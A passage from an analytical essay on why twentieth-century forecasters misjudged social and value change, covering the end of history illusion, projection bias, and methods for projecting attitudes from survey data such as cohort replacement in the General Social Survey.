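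The concession is slightly overstated, because the anthropologist Margaret Mead had written a paper on the subject for the same issue. She wrote that American families of the time married early, had children at once and prepared girls mainly for the home. She then described several ways this might change. In one, boys and girls would get similar schooling and face similar demands as citizens and workers, and people would form many kinds of household besides the married couple. In another, women would work outside the home, but mainly in teaching, nursing and other caring jobs. Mead also warned that new ways of living might provoke a "counter-revolution" to restore the home, restrict sexual freedom and limit women's development.

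Much of this resembles what followed, including the backlash. But Mead gave no dates or probabilities, and she also described a future in which the existing pattern hardened and spread abroad. She expected fear of overpopulation to be a main cause of change. A scorer could not credit her with a correct prediction, though she clearly had not assumed that the family would stay the same. Bell left her subject out of his general account of where change would come from.

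In their paper for the Commission, Kahn and Wiener predicted that values would change but assumed that institutions would mostly stay the same. They expected values centred on work, achievement and advancement to erode in rich countries, and more secular and perhaps self-indulgent values to become central. They assumed that long-established states would see only a few minor border changes, and they listed East Germany as a rising power. By 2000, East Germany no longer existed, and the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia had broken up. Kahn and Wiener had deliberately left wars, revolutions and similar shocks out of this "surprise-free" projection, and warned that a third of a century without surprises would be very surprising.

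They were also too optimistic about American output. Kahn and Wiener's best estimate for 2000 was near the top of a range that ended just under $4 trillion, but the actual figure, in 1965 dollars, was roughly $2 trillion. Time reported that the Commission's forecast was too low by about $5 trillion, apparently because its writer compared a figure in 1965 dollars with one in 1990s dollars.

### Social changes that did not come

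Rejeski and Olson recount that by about 1980, critics of futurism were asking what had happened to the "leisure society" that Bell and others had expected automation to bring. Keynes had made much the same prediction around 1930. Someone who assumed in 1967 that most adults would still have full-time jobs in 2000 would have been more accurate than the people who thought hardest about how automation would change working life.

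According to Time's 1960s essay *The Futurists*, the designer Buckminster Fuller expected politics to fade away once everyone had plenty. Americans are far richer now and at least as divided over politics. Like Keynes, Fuller assumed that people compete because they lack things and will largely stop once they have enough. But people also compete for status and over whose values the law should follow, and higher incomes don't settle either contest.

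Schools also changed less than some forecasters expected. In his paper for the Commission, the psychologist George Miller described a trial in Palo Alto, California, in which children worked at terminals connected to a central computer. They learned about as much as in ordinary lessons and enjoyed it more. He thought schools might look very different by 2000 if the enthusiasm lasted. He also described networks that would let distant scholars share data and work together. These had arrived by 2000, but most pupils still sat in a class with one teacher. Miller was right about the networks but overestimated how much they would change schools, the opposite of Seaborg's mistake about the home.

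Some forecasters wrote almost entirely about social change. A few years after the Commission's papers appeared, a group of writers published *Woman in the Year 2000*, a book of fantasy and fiction. According to Time, they imagined couples renegotiating their marriage contracts at intervals, banks and post offices giving out free contraceptives, babies growing in artificial wombs, and everyone accepting homosexuality. The public did become much more accepting of homosexuality, but renegotiable marriage contracts remained rare, and nobody had grown a baby in an artificial womb by 2000. The writers noticed what Bell missed, but they expected some changes to go much further than they did.

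### Forecasters who saw the gap at the time

Forecasters in the 1960s knew they needed to think about values. Helmer-Hirschberg (1966), *A Use of Simulation for the Study of Future Values*, describes a workshop that Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation designed for a 1966 conference on technology and American values. Participants would act out social planning to morally evaluate different futures. Helmer's colleague Nicholas Rescher worried about how societies would pass on good values as older institutions for teaching them declined (Rescher (1967), *Value-Considerations in Public Policy Issues of the Year 2000*).

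In his paper for the Commission, "Can Social Predictions Be Evaluated?", Iklé separated predicting what will happen from predicting what people will think of it. Someone planning a July trip to Paris can't predict the temperature long in advance but knows what temperatures are comfortable. A chemist designing a perfume can predict its boiling point but not whether people will like the smell. A committee on the social effects of technology has trouble with both, and Iklé thought predicting what people will think was harder.

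Iklé saw no harm in assuming fixed values for routine questions. A government deciding how many dentists to train can safely assume that people will still dislike tooth decay. But he warned that for larger questions "we may mislead ourselves badly if we assume constant values". His example was space travel, which nearly everyone in 1967 expected to matter greatly in 2000. He wondered whether a NASA mission would by then get as little public notice as a new dam in Oklahoma did in 1967. He was largely right, since most shuttle flights of the 1990s attracted little public attention.

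Iklé was less successful in suggesting that many people might come to prefer an economy that no longer grew. He also remarked that many people in 1967 favoured a stagnant population, which had been thought bad a few decades earlier. Many governments have since started to worry about falling birth rates, so a forecaster who extended this trend would have got the direction wrong.

Iklé also thought that forecasters choose subjects that have troubled them recently. He wrote that the Commission's agenda was almost identical to that of President Johnson's "Great Society", the social reform programme Johnson had announced a year earlier. If he was right, forecasters could be correct about every subject on their list and still leave out the one that people came to care about most.

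Iklé returned to the problem in *Social Forecasting and the Problem of Changing Values* (1971), a RAND paper he wrote mainly for Soviet and East European social scientists. He called predicting value changes "difficult and neglected", but essential for any forecast more than about three to five years ahead. His main example began with a city deciding how many homes to build. The planners need a population forecast, which depends on how many children parents will want. Planners who instead want to influence population size must know which policies the public and the legislature will accept, which also depends on values.

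Changes in abortion law can have a large effect on birth rates. Hungary's birth rate fell from an average of 21 per thousand people in the five years before it legalised abortion in 1956 to 15 in the five years after. Several East European countries had both relaxed and tightened their laws since the war, while Western countries had been relaxing theirs for ten or fifteen years. Iklé asked whether anyone could have predicted that shift 15 or 20 years in advance, and called the question "perhaps embarrassing" for forecasters. An American who extended the trend in 1971 would have been right about the Supreme Court establishing a right to abortion in 1973, but would not have foreseen the Court withdrawing it in 2022.

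Iklé's paper also describes forecasters who were certain that society would change. He wrote that planners in communist countries had to fit social development into a single forecast from the early nineteenth century. Some presented this future as inevitable, and so hid the fact that they were imposing their own preferences on the next generation.

Neither of Iklé's papers gives a reliable way to predict values, and his own guesses had mixed results. But the papers show that forecasters after 1967 who treated values as fixed could have known this was an assumption.

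### Judging from a few documents

The main cases look like this side by side.

| Forecaster | Technology or income | Institutions and values | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keynes, 1930 | Living standards four to eight times higher in a century | 15-hour week; love of money eventually despised; wives still at home | Income within his range; hours far longer; most wives took paid work |
| Ogburn, 1946 | Families buy aircraft | Fewer children as a result | Few bought aircraft; births rose |
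| Seaborg, 1960s | Robot maids | Housewives remain | No such robots by 2000; most women in paid work |
| Fuller, 1960s | General plenty | Politics fades away | Much higher incomes; politics as heated as before |
| Kahn and Wiener, 1967 | Fast growth and widespread automation | Work values erode; borders of older states hold | Slower growth; the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up |
| Miller, 1967 | Computer terminals and scholarly networks | Schools may look very different | Networks came; most classrooms kept their form |
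| Mead, 1967 | Reliable control of conception | Several possible futures for sex roles | Parts of more than one came about |

These cases show that forecasters don't always assume society will stay the same, but they can't show how often forecasters do. The documents aren't a random sample, and prominent people in Britain or the United States wrote nearly all of them. A different selection could easily make forecasters look wiser or more foolish.

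Famous failures are especially easy to find. In 1876 William Orton, the president of Western Union, refused to buy the telephone patents for $100,000, and American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* (2026) retells the story 150 years later. People seldom repeat stories about executives who turned down a bad invention. Similarly, Turchin found that some of the old predictions collected in *The Future That Never Was* had succeeded just as spectacularly as others had failed, although the title suggests that nearly all of them failed.

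Some forecasters would also object to being judged on accuracy. Oxenfeldt (1973), in *Futurism*, reported that futurists rejected that test because much of their purpose was to prevent the events they described. If people heed a warning, the forecast will later look wrong. This defence works for Mead's counter-revolution or a warning about surveillance, but not for Keynes's fifteen-hour week, because he hoped it would happen.

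Hindsight affects which assumptions readers notice. Seaborg's assumption that there would still be housewives stands out because so many women later took jobs. Forecasters get little credit for correctly assuming that an institution would last. In his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, H. G. Wells predicted "atomic bombs" partly by assuming that nations would still be preparing for war with one another decades later. Bell asked in 1967 whether a national society could sensibly keep its "crazy-quilt pattern of fifty states", but the United States still has fifty states.

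## Why forecasters leave society unchanged

Twentieth-century forecasters predicted too much social change in some areas and too little in others. *What we got wrong*, from the European Union Institute for Security Studies, gives an example of each: futurists predicted the end of marriage, which didn't happen, and failed to predict that women would enter paid work in large numbers. Any explanation of why forecasters leave society unchanged should therefore be checked against their exaggerated forecasts too. A bias that always makes people expect too little change can't explain why Keynes expected a fifteen-hour working week.

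Psychologists have collected the most data, but mainly on how ordinary people predict changes in themselves. Explanations based on how forecasters work are more directly relevant, but the evidence for them comes mostly from what forecasters have written about their own profession.

### The end of history illusion

*The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) reports studies of more than 19,000 adults aged 18 to 68. Most were recruited through the website of a French television programme about happiness, and about 80% of those recruits were women. The paper compares how much people at each age expected to change over the next ten years with how much people ten years older remembered changing over the last ten. For example, it compares the expectations of 30-year-olds with the memories of 40-year-olds, since both concern ages 30 to 40.

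To measure values, the researchers asked 2,717 people to rate the importance of ten basic values, such as success, security and hedonism. Participants then rated the same values either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to in ten years. To measure preferences, the researchers asked another 7,130 people for their favourite music, food, hobby and type of holiday, and for the name of their best friend. These participants said whether each answer had been different ten years ago, or would be different in ten years.

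In both studies, people expected to change less than people ten years older remembered changing. The gap was smaller among older participants, but even those over 50 showed it. Quoidbach and his colleagues called this the end of history illusion, because people seemed to think they had recently become the person they would always be.

They also tested whether the illusion could cost people money. They recruited 170 people online and asked some of them what they would pay today to see their current favourite band in ten years. The average answer was $129. The others were asked what they would pay to see their favourite band from ten years ago play in the coming week, and their average was $80. Some of this difference may come from people expecting concert ticket prices to rise.

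The gap between expectations and memories could also mean that people exaggerate how much they have changed. This is less likely when they are asked about best friends, because few people would misremember who theirs was. For personality, Quoidbach and colleagues compared their results with a survey that had tested 3,808 American adults twice, about ten years apart. They measured change with a correlation, which is 1 if nothing changes and falls as change increases. It was 0.52 for the Americans' actual change, 0.51 for the change the French participants remembered, and 0.65 for the change they expected. This suggests that the participants remembered accurately but predicted too little change. The researchers had no similar data for values or preferences.

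### Criticisms and replications

According to Big Think, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg objected that people can expect to change without being able to predict any particular change. If you think each of your five favourites has a 60% chance of lasting ten years, your best prediction for each is that it will stay the same, even though you expect two of the five to change.

Quoidbach and colleagues partly dealt with this by asking another 1,163 people how much they had changed, or would change, as a person. People still expected less change than older people remembered. But a detail in their supplement supports Ellenberg. Participants in the preference study answered on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different". The standardised effect was only 0.06 on that scale, but rose to 0.19 when the researchers reduced the answers to "same" or "different".

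Jarrett (2013), in *The "end of history illusion" illusion*, criticized the study for relying on memories instead of data on actual change. Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, collected such data by following 155 American students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months. Both groups changed more than they had predicted, by an average of 0.72 standard deviations across measures of personality, values and general knowledge. They also changed more than they later remembered, by 0.51 standard deviations. The students had mainly failed to foresee getting worse. In the group followed for a year, students whose personality scores fell had expected them to rise by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale, but the scores dropped by an average of 12.

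Some of this "actual change" is probably noise. People who haven't changed will still give slightly different answers a year later, which makes their predictions of no change look wrong. The same problem affects the comparison with the American survey. If scores on its personality test would have correlated at 0.8 when people retook it a few weeks later, the corrected figure for real change is about 0.52 ÷ 0.8 = 0.65, the same as the French participants' predictions. The test may have been more reliable than that, in which case some of the illusion remains.

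Psychologists have also disagreed about whether people underestimate how much their life satisfaction will change. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?*, followed 2,390 Americans through three waves of a long-running survey. Most either predicted the amount of change correctly (38%) or expected too much (26%), while 36% expected too little. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, reanalysed the survey and found that people underestimated their change by an average of 0.15 points on an 11-point scale. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’*, got nearly the same result when they ignored the direction of change. When they took direction into account, they found the opposite, as adults under 60 had expected to become more satisfied than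 they did.

These results are compatible because some people's gains cancelled out other people's losses, so average satisfaction hardly moved over about twenty years. A forecaster who had assumed that nobody would change would have been wrong about most individuals but right about the national average. A country's average view can also change without anyone changing their mind, through cohort replacement (older people die and younger people with other views take their place). So people who underestimate how much they themselves will change may not underestimate how much society will.

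The illusion may not be universal either. *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* (Guo and Spina, 2019) found it in British students but not in Chinese students in Macau. When the students rated ten values, both groups expected almost exactly the same amount of change over the next ten years, but the British students remembered more change over the last ten. But when asked directly how much their values would change, the Chinese students expected more change than the British students did.

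People may be especially bad at judging how much personality changes. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change between the ages of 15 and 90. The participants thought personality traits changed less than nearly all the others. But data on 166,971 people in four countries showed that average traits changed about as much as income, health or life satisfaction, and often more. The researchers concluded that the misconception was apparently unique to personality. If so, we can infer little from it about how people forecast marriage or work.

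### Projection bias

Economists have a simple model of a similar mistake, projection bias, which is the tendency to assume that one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones. Write *u*(*c*, *s*) for how much a person with tastes *s* enjoys something *c*. If their tastes are *s*′ now and will be *s* later, the model of George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin (2003) gives their prediction of how much they will enjoy it as

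(1 − *α*) × *u*(*c*, *s*) + *α* × *u*(*c*, *s*′),

where *α* is between 0 and 1. Someone with *α* = 0 predicts their future tastes perfectly, and someone with *α* = 1 assumes they won't change at all.

The concert experiment illustrates this, if prices roughly measure enjoyment. Suppose that in ten years people will value their current favourite band at $80, as others now value their old favourites. If they would pay $178 to see it this week, their prediction of $129 is halfway between the two, so *α* is 0.5. The researchers didn't ask what people would pay to see their current favourite now, so nobody can calculate the true *α*.

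Nautilus' *Why Futurism Has a Cultural Blindspot* uses projection bias to explain why people expect future culture to be much like today's. This assumes that a bias about one's own future tastes extends to other people's. Louis Renoult and colleagues tested part of this assumption in 2016 and found that young people expected their own tastes to change less by age 70 than a typical peer's. The bias seems to be weaker when people think about others, as forecasters of society mostly do.

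In the model, a prediction always falls between present tastes and true future tastes, so people can underestimate change but never overestimate it. That fits Seaborg's prediction of a housewife with a robot maid, but not the predictions of Keynes or Fuller. A forecaster might overestimate social change by expecting everyone else to adopt the forecaster's own tastes. Keynes already found the love of money distasteful and predicted that the public would come to agree. But this explanation is speculation about one man, and the experiments don't test it.

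### How people picture a changing society

People readily predict change when researchers ask them about society rather than themselves. *Folk theory of social change*, by Kashima, Bain and colleagues, describes a common Western belief that industrialisation turns close communities, where people look after one another, into societies where they mostly deal with each other through markets. People use this belief to predict a society's future and to guess its past.

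Kashima, Shi and colleagues, in *Globalization and folk theory of social change*, found similar expectations outside the West. In one of their studies, 320 participants in China, Australia and Japan thought their society was becoming more competent but less warm and moral. Bain, Kroonenberg and Kashima, in *Cultural Beliefs About Societal Change*, reanalysed the answers and found two other common beliefs about where society was heading. *Lay people expect social modernization will bring more societal well-being* reports that people in all seven countries studied, including the United States, Malaysia and Austria, expected their society to become more "agentic", or focused on individual competence and achievement.

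People also tend to believe that morals have been getting worse. In *The Illusion of Moral Decline* (2023), Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert found this belief in at least 60 countries. But over decades of surveys, people's ratings of how kind or honest others were at the time stayed about the same.

These studies are evidence that people can imagine society changing. They may even help explain some exaggerated forecasts, since a forecaster who believes that modern life weakens every close bond might well predict the end of marriage. But participants were asked about broad qualities such as warmth and competence, and most were members of the public. Someone could expect a colder society in 2050 and still picture it with the same schools and working week.

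Experts also expect social change when someone asks them about it. In a survey by Elon University, 84% of 666 experts said significant social and civic innovation would occur by 2030. Almost any new charity or voting rule could count as such innovation, so their agreement is not very informative. But it shows that an expert who leaves social change out of a forecast may still expect it.

### Cascio's reasons

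In a January 2012 essay, reprinted in 33rd Square's *Open the Future* (2012), the futurist Jamais Cascio noted that futurists were still predicting much the same technologies as ten years before. Artificial intelligence, 3D printers, life extension and space colonies had all been in *Transhuman Space*, a science fiction game he worked on between 2001 and 2003. He thought social and cultural changes had mattered more since then, and that futurists had hardly imagined them.

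Cascio lists three causes. First, futurists habitually write about technology, which is easy to describe and which businesses will pay to hear about. Second, social and political forecasts are messy and partisan, so making them risks angering clients or seeming biased. Third, futurism has mostly followed the interests of politically dominant men. He adds that there is no clear model of social change, which the blogger rfmcdonald counts as a fourth reason.

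He offers no data for these, only his experience. His claim that futurists are "almost too good" at predicting technology also conflicts with the scored forecasts, of which fewer than half came true. Some of the surprises on his list are things that stayed the same. He says futurists hadn't imagined that Korea would still be divided, or that there would be no major act of nuclear or biological terrorism. In those cases they expected too much change. Cascio may have made the same mistake when he listed the "death spiral of the European Union". The EU has since lost Britain but still has 27 members.

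His point about clients is plausible, since Keynes and the Commission on the Year 2000 were not selling technology forecasts to companies, and both wrote at length about society. But it can explain only why paid forecasters say little about social change, not why unpaid ones got it wrong. Overcoming Bias' *On Futurism* argues more broadly that hardly anyone becomes well known for what they say about the future, because people listen mainly to those already famous for something else. If so, forecasters have little reason to be accurate about either technology or society.

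Some evidence supports Cascio's point about men. Mead and *Woman in the Year 2000* discussed changes in women's lives that Bell overlooked, although some of their predictions went too far. These few cases suggest that forecasters' backgrounds have more effect on which subjects they notice than on how well they predict them.

### Seeming to take sides

Someone who publicly predicts that a country will legalise a drug may sound as if they want it to. A cautious forecaster might therefore leave legalisation out of a forecast, while a campaigner might exaggerate how soon it will come.

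The closest experimental evidence is indirect. *Collective futures*, by Bain, Hornsey and colleagues, reports eight studies in which 595 people in total imagined the society of 2050 after a change such as looser abortion laws, legal marijuana or a different balance of power between religions. Participants who thought the change would make people warmer and more moral tended to support it today. People's predictions about society are therefore correlated with their political views, although the studies can't show which causes which. They also don't show that professional forecasters keep quiet for fear of seeming biased.

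### Missing data and weak theories

Technical forecasters can often extend a measured trend, such as engine horsepower or aircraft top speed, which engineers have recorded for decades. Before the 1970s, survey researchers rarely asked the same questions about values year after year, so a forecaster in 1967 could not have plotted a trend in approval of working mothers. In Mullins's study, forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded far more often than those based on expert judgement.

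But this can't explain some of the best-known omissions. Bell's Commission could have foreseen women's move into paid work by extrapolating from official figures, but it gave the subject little attention. Better data would help only if forecasters thought to look at it.

Weak social theory is more likely to make forecasters exaggerate social change than overlook it. According to modernization theory, economic growth changes a society's culture and psychology in systematic ways. *Folk beliefs of cultural changes in China* notes that many ordinary people believe something similar, but that researchers have found traditional values and practices surviving in modernized societies. A forecaster who relied on the theory could easily predict too much change.

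Newer theories may do better. *Global directions of change in moral norms* tests the theory that some moral positions have an advantage because the arguments for them are stronger, and that this advantage is the same in every society. If so, opinion on a given issue should move in a similar direction in different countries. This would help a forecaster predict which way opinion will go, but not when a legislature will act or how families will behave afterwards.

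### Simplifying on purpose

Some forecasters deliberately hold society fixed. We know this because Black, like Kahn and Wiener, wrote about the practice. The choice is often reasonable, but it causes trouble when readers or the forecaster forget that it was an assumption.

A forecaster can also leave society unchanged without meaning to, by the same logic as in Ellenberg's objection. Suppose someone in 1967 gave each of twenty institutions a 30% chance of changing greatly by 2000. They would expect about six to change. But if they had to describe a single future, they might pick the most likely outcome for each institution and describe a society in which none had changed greatly. If the changes were independent, the chance of that future would be 0.7²⁰, or less than one in a thousand, even though the forecaster could be right about each institution separately.

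Exaggerated forecasts often go wrong in a different way. Keynes and Fuller each reasoned from a single cause, greater wealth, to one response, and gave too little weight to other possible responses.

### Comparing the explanations

| Explanation | Evidence | Could it explain too little change? | Could it explain too much? |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of history illusion and projection bias | Experiments on individuals, with disputed size | Yes | Not directly |
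| Folk theories of social change | Surveys and experiments, mostly with the public | Only for changes outside the usual story | Yes |
| Clients pay for technology | Cascio's experience | Yes, by omission | No |
| Fear of seeming partisan | Indirect experiments | Yes | Yes, for campaigners |
| Forecasters' own interests | A few historical cases | Yes | Yes |
| Lack of data | Better results from measured trends | Partly | Partly |
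| Weak social theory | Mixed results from existing theories | Yes | Yes |
| Deliberate simplification | Forecasters' own statements | Yes | No |
| Separate best guesses | Arithmetic | Yes | No |

Many old forecasts probably show an unchanged society because forecasters simplified deliberately or made a separate best guess about each change, since neither requires them to believe that society will stay the same. Researchers could check this by asking forecasters to describe the future and to give the probability of each change. If the probabilities were accurate but the descriptions showed a society much like today's, the format would be the cause. If the probabilities were also too low, forecasters would be underestimating social change.

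Tetlock's study of borders comes closest to such a test. His forecasters gave probabilities, so they didn't have to choose a single future. On average they still gave border changes too low a probability, though this was clear only over five years. The format of forecasts may therefore not fully explain the bias towards no change, but a few dozen people forecasting borders can't show how large the remaining bias is, or whether it applies to families and morals.

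## Surveys and population data as a basis for projecting values

Forecasters now have fifty years of answers to the same survey questions about values, which the Commission on the Year 2000 lacked. The surveys record people's ages, so researchers can estimate how much of a trend comes from people changing their minds and how much from cohort replacement, as younger generations take the place of older ones. Cohort replacement is easier to project, because most of the adults of 2046 are already old enough to have answered a survey.

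### Two long-running surveys

The main American source is the General Social Survey (GSS), which NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, has run since 1972. NORC interviewed about 1,500 adults in most years until 1994 and has interviewed about 3,000 every other year since. Many questions have kept the same wording for decades. In one, respondents say whether sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are always wrong, almost always wrong, sometimes wrong or not wrong at all. For the newest wave, in 2024, NORC combined face-to-face interviews with online questionnaires (NORC, *America's Social Mirror*, 2025).

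The World Values Survey, which the political scientist Ronald Inglehart led for many years, has asked people around the world similar questions since 1981. Its questions include whether divorce or euthanasia is ever justifiable and which qualities children should learn at home. The seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022, and the organisers scheduled an eighth for 2024 to 2026.

Both surveys normally use a new sample of people each time, so they can show that Swedes born in the 1950s have become more tolerant on average, but not which Swedes changed their minds.

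Fewer people now agree to take part in surveys. The GSS response rate fell from 82% in 1993 to 61% in 2016 (Kranjac and Wagmiller 2021, *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*). NORC adjusts its results to match the census on age, race, education and region, but this can't fully correct for people who refuse because of their opinions. Gummer (2019, *Assessing Trends and Decomposing Change*) found that refusals had distorted the mix of birth cohorts only slightly in the American and German surveys. This is reassuring for cohort analysis, but Gummer's data stop in 2012, before the GSS moved partly online.

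### Splitting a trend in two

Suppose three equally large age groups support a policy at rates of 30%, 50% and 70%, with the oldest least in favour. Average support is 50%. Over the next twenty years, the oldest group dies and a new group of the same size, with 80% support, reaches adulthood. Average support rises to (50 + 70 + 80) ÷ 3, or about 67%, although nobody changed their mind.

In general, if new people replace a share *r* of the population,

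change in support = *r* × (*N* − *O*) + (1 − *r*) × *C*,

where *N* is support among the newcomers, *O* is support among the people they replaced, and *C* is the average change among everyone else. In the example, *r* is one third, *N* − *O* is 50 points and *C* is zero, so support rises by 16.7 points. If the two surviving groups had also become 6 points more favourable, that would have added 4 points, bringing support to about 71%.

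Real surveys cover dozens of birth years, so researchers often use a regression method that the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh published in 1989. They fit the equation

support = *a* + *b*₁ × survey year + *b*₂ × birth year.

Multiplying *b*₁ by the number of years between the first and last surveys gives the change within cohorts. Multiplying *b*₂ by the increase in respondents' average birth year gives the contribution of cohort replacement.

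The projection in this example depends on people who haven't yet answered a survey. If the new group's support turned out to be 60% instead of 80%, the average after twenty years would be 60% instead of 67%. The example also shows why such trends slow down. If each later group also had 80% support, replacement would add 10 points in the following twenty years and about 3 in the twenty after that.

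The method can't separate the effects of birth year from those of age, because a person's age is the survey year minus their birth year. If 70-year-olds are less tolerant than 30-year-olds, the reason may be when they grew up, or people may become less tolerant as they age. Only the first explanation implies that the country will become more tolerant as younger generations replace older ones.

After a national survey on free speech for communists, atheists and others, the sociologist Samuel Stouffer forecast in 1955 that rising education would make Americans more tolerant, but that an ageing population might dampen the effect. Davis (2011), in *A Generation of Attitude Trends Among U.S. Households*, concluded from later data that Stouffer was right about education but wrong about ageing, because the average age of adults changes too slowly to drive most trends.

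Davis compared 43 attitudes in the General Social Survey of 1972–76 with those of 2006–08. Most of the sizeable changes were toward liberal views. White support for a law against racial discrimination in house sales, for example, rose from 32% to 74%. On average, cohort replacement and rising education accounted for the whole liberal shift, since other influences had pushed people slightly in a conservative direction.

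Davis also made the unusually specific forecast that liberal gains from rising education and from each new cohort's upbringing would end around 2023, along with the gap in views between old and young. Americans born after about 1949 were no more likely to finish high school than those born just before them, and he assumed that the liberal influence of upbringing had stalled too. The gap has not closed on every issue, since younger Americans are still much more likely than older ones to support same-sex marriage. Davis's measure of schooling also missed the growth in college degrees, which about 30% of Americans aged 25 and over had in 2010 and nearly 38% had in 2022.

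### How often adults change their minds

Projecting values from cohorts works only if most adults keep their views. Between 2006 and 2014, the GSS interviewed some people three times, two years apart. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) used these interviews to study how stable 183 attitudes and behaviours were.

They reasoned that if people's changes last, their second answer should predict their third better than their first answer does. If people instead have a settled view and their answers wobble around it, the first two answers should be equally good predictors. For answers *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃, the model is

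*y*₃ = *α* + *β* × [*φ* × *y*₂ + (1 − *φ*) × *y*₁].

A *φ* of 0.5 means that views are settled, and a value closer to 1 means that some people have changed for good. *β* measures how consistently people answer.

One question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If these changes were all temporary or mistaken, about half of the 257 would give the new answer again in the third interview by chance. 147 did, which is about 18 more than expected, or less than 1% of the sample.

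About 40% of the items showed no evidence of lasting change. For most items, less than 1% of people changed lastingly over two years, and the share never exceeded 5%. It was highest for confidence in the federal executive, confidence in banks and people's belief that they could find a good job. The study period included a financial crisis and a new president. On some items, such as whether most people can be trusted, only respondents aged 30 or younger showed lasting change.

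Other panels have followed people for longer. In *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, Lersch (2023) used surveys lasting up to 36 years and found lasting change on most questions. But the change averaged only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years, according to Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*. That equals 3.5 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly. In their own analysis of 609 questions in five countries, Edelmann and colleagues found that change during the surveys accounted, on average, for less than 10% of the lasting variation in people's answers.

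For most subjects, forecasters can therefore reasonably start by assuming that adults keep their views. But if everyone moved the same distance in the same direction, the constant *α* in Kiley and Vaisey's model would absorb the shift and *φ* would not reflect it. Small changes can also add up. If 1% of people changed their minds every two years, always in the same direction, opinion would move by about 10 points in twenty years.

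### Same-sex relationships and marriage

Gay rights were the clearest exception in the GSS interviews. All six questions on the subject showed lasting change. Support for legal marijuana also rose quickly in those years, but mostly because younger cohorts replaced older ones.

The share of Americans who said that same-sex relations were "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018. Kranjac and Wagmiller used Firebaugh's method to divide the change, in percentage points, as follows.

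| Period | Change within cohorts | Cohort replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | +21.0 | +8.2 |
| 1973–2018 | +27.2 | +17.4 |

Until 1991 the two processes almost cancelled out, so national opinion hardly moved even though each new cohort was more accepting than the last. A forecaster in 1991 who projected only cohort replacement, at its rate since 1973, would have expected about 22% acceptance by 2018, which is the right direction but less than half the actual level.

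Kranjac and Wagmiller suggest several reasons why people changed their minds. More Americans knew someone who was openly gay, campaigners increasingly appealed to civil rights, and states began to legalise same-sex marriage. Their method can't show how much each of these reasons mattered.

Opinion on same-sex marriage changed even faster. Rosenfeld concluded in *Moving a Mountain* that no other measured American attitude had changed as much or as quickly. The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do* reported that since 2004 support had risen from 20% to 49% among people born between 1928 and 1945, and from 45% to 78% among those born after 1980. Rosenfeld also noticed that the GSS had dropped "should" from its marriage question between 2006 and 2018. After the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015, a respondent could therefore agree that same-sex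 couples have the right to marry while believing they shouldn't have it.

Extending the rapid rise in support for same-sex marriage would also have produced a wrong forecast. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) put support for legal same-sex marriage at 27% in 1996, 71% in 2022 and 65% in May 2026. A straight line through the first two figures would have reached about 78% in 2026. Support among Republicans fell from 55% in 2022 to 37% in 2026, while Democrats' views stayed the same. Cohort replacement can't explain a drop of that size in four years, though some of it may come from people switching parties.

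In *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024) studied 56 World Values Survey questions in eight countries between 1981 and 2020. They compared a model that used only people's birth cohort with one that also let each cohort's views change over time. For American views on homosexuality, the simpler model explained about 67% as much variation as the fuller one. Kranjac and Wagmiller attributed only 37% of the American trend to cohort replacement. The two figures are compatible because the 67% includes differences between cohorts that already existed at the start, while the 37% is a share of the change since then.

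Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey also asked 802 people online how hard others in their country would find it to discuss each question. Views on the more awkward subjects tended to change somewhat more through cohort replacement, perhaps because people rarely hear arguments about them. The most common result, however, was that opinion barely changed in four decades.

### Inglehart's theory of security

Projecting values beyond the people already surveyed requires a theory of what the next cohort will value. In *The Silent Revolution* (1977), Inglehart argued that people give priority to whatever is scarce, and that their basic priorities form before adulthood and mostly last. People who grew up with war or poverty would go on valuing order and economic security, while people who grew up safe and prosperous would care more about self-expression and having a say. Keynes had expected the love of money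 to fade as countries became rich. Inglehart's theory makes a similar prediction but adds a mechanism and a timescale, because a society's values change as people who grew up in prosperity replace their elders.

He tested it by asking people to choose their country's two most important goals from a list of four: maintaining order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government and protecting free speech. He called those who chose the first two materialists and those who chose the last two postmaterialists. In six West European countries in 1970, materialists far outnumbered postmaterialists among older people, while the two groups were about equal among the youngest adults. Surveys over the following decades found that the younger cohorts stayed more postmaterialist as they aged, which is good evidence that their values were not just an effect of being young.

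The measure itself is weaker because its list mentions prices but not jobs, as the political scientists Harold Clarke and Nitish Dutt pointed out in 1991. When inflation is low and unemployment is high, someone worried about losing their job has little reason to choose "fighting rising prices", and so may look less materialist. Other critics argued that young people were more often postmaterialist because they had spent longer in education, which would mean that security in childhood mattered less than Inglehart thought.

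Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey's results give Inglehart's theory mixed support. Where views on divorce, euthanasia and homosexuality changed a lot, they often differed by cohort, as the theory predicts. But views on which qualities children should learn, several of which Inglehart used to measure basic values, changed mostly within cohorts. The theory is more useful for predicting the direction of change over several decades than for predicting when a particular change will happen. Using it to forecast values in the 2050s also requires predicting how secure today's children will feel.

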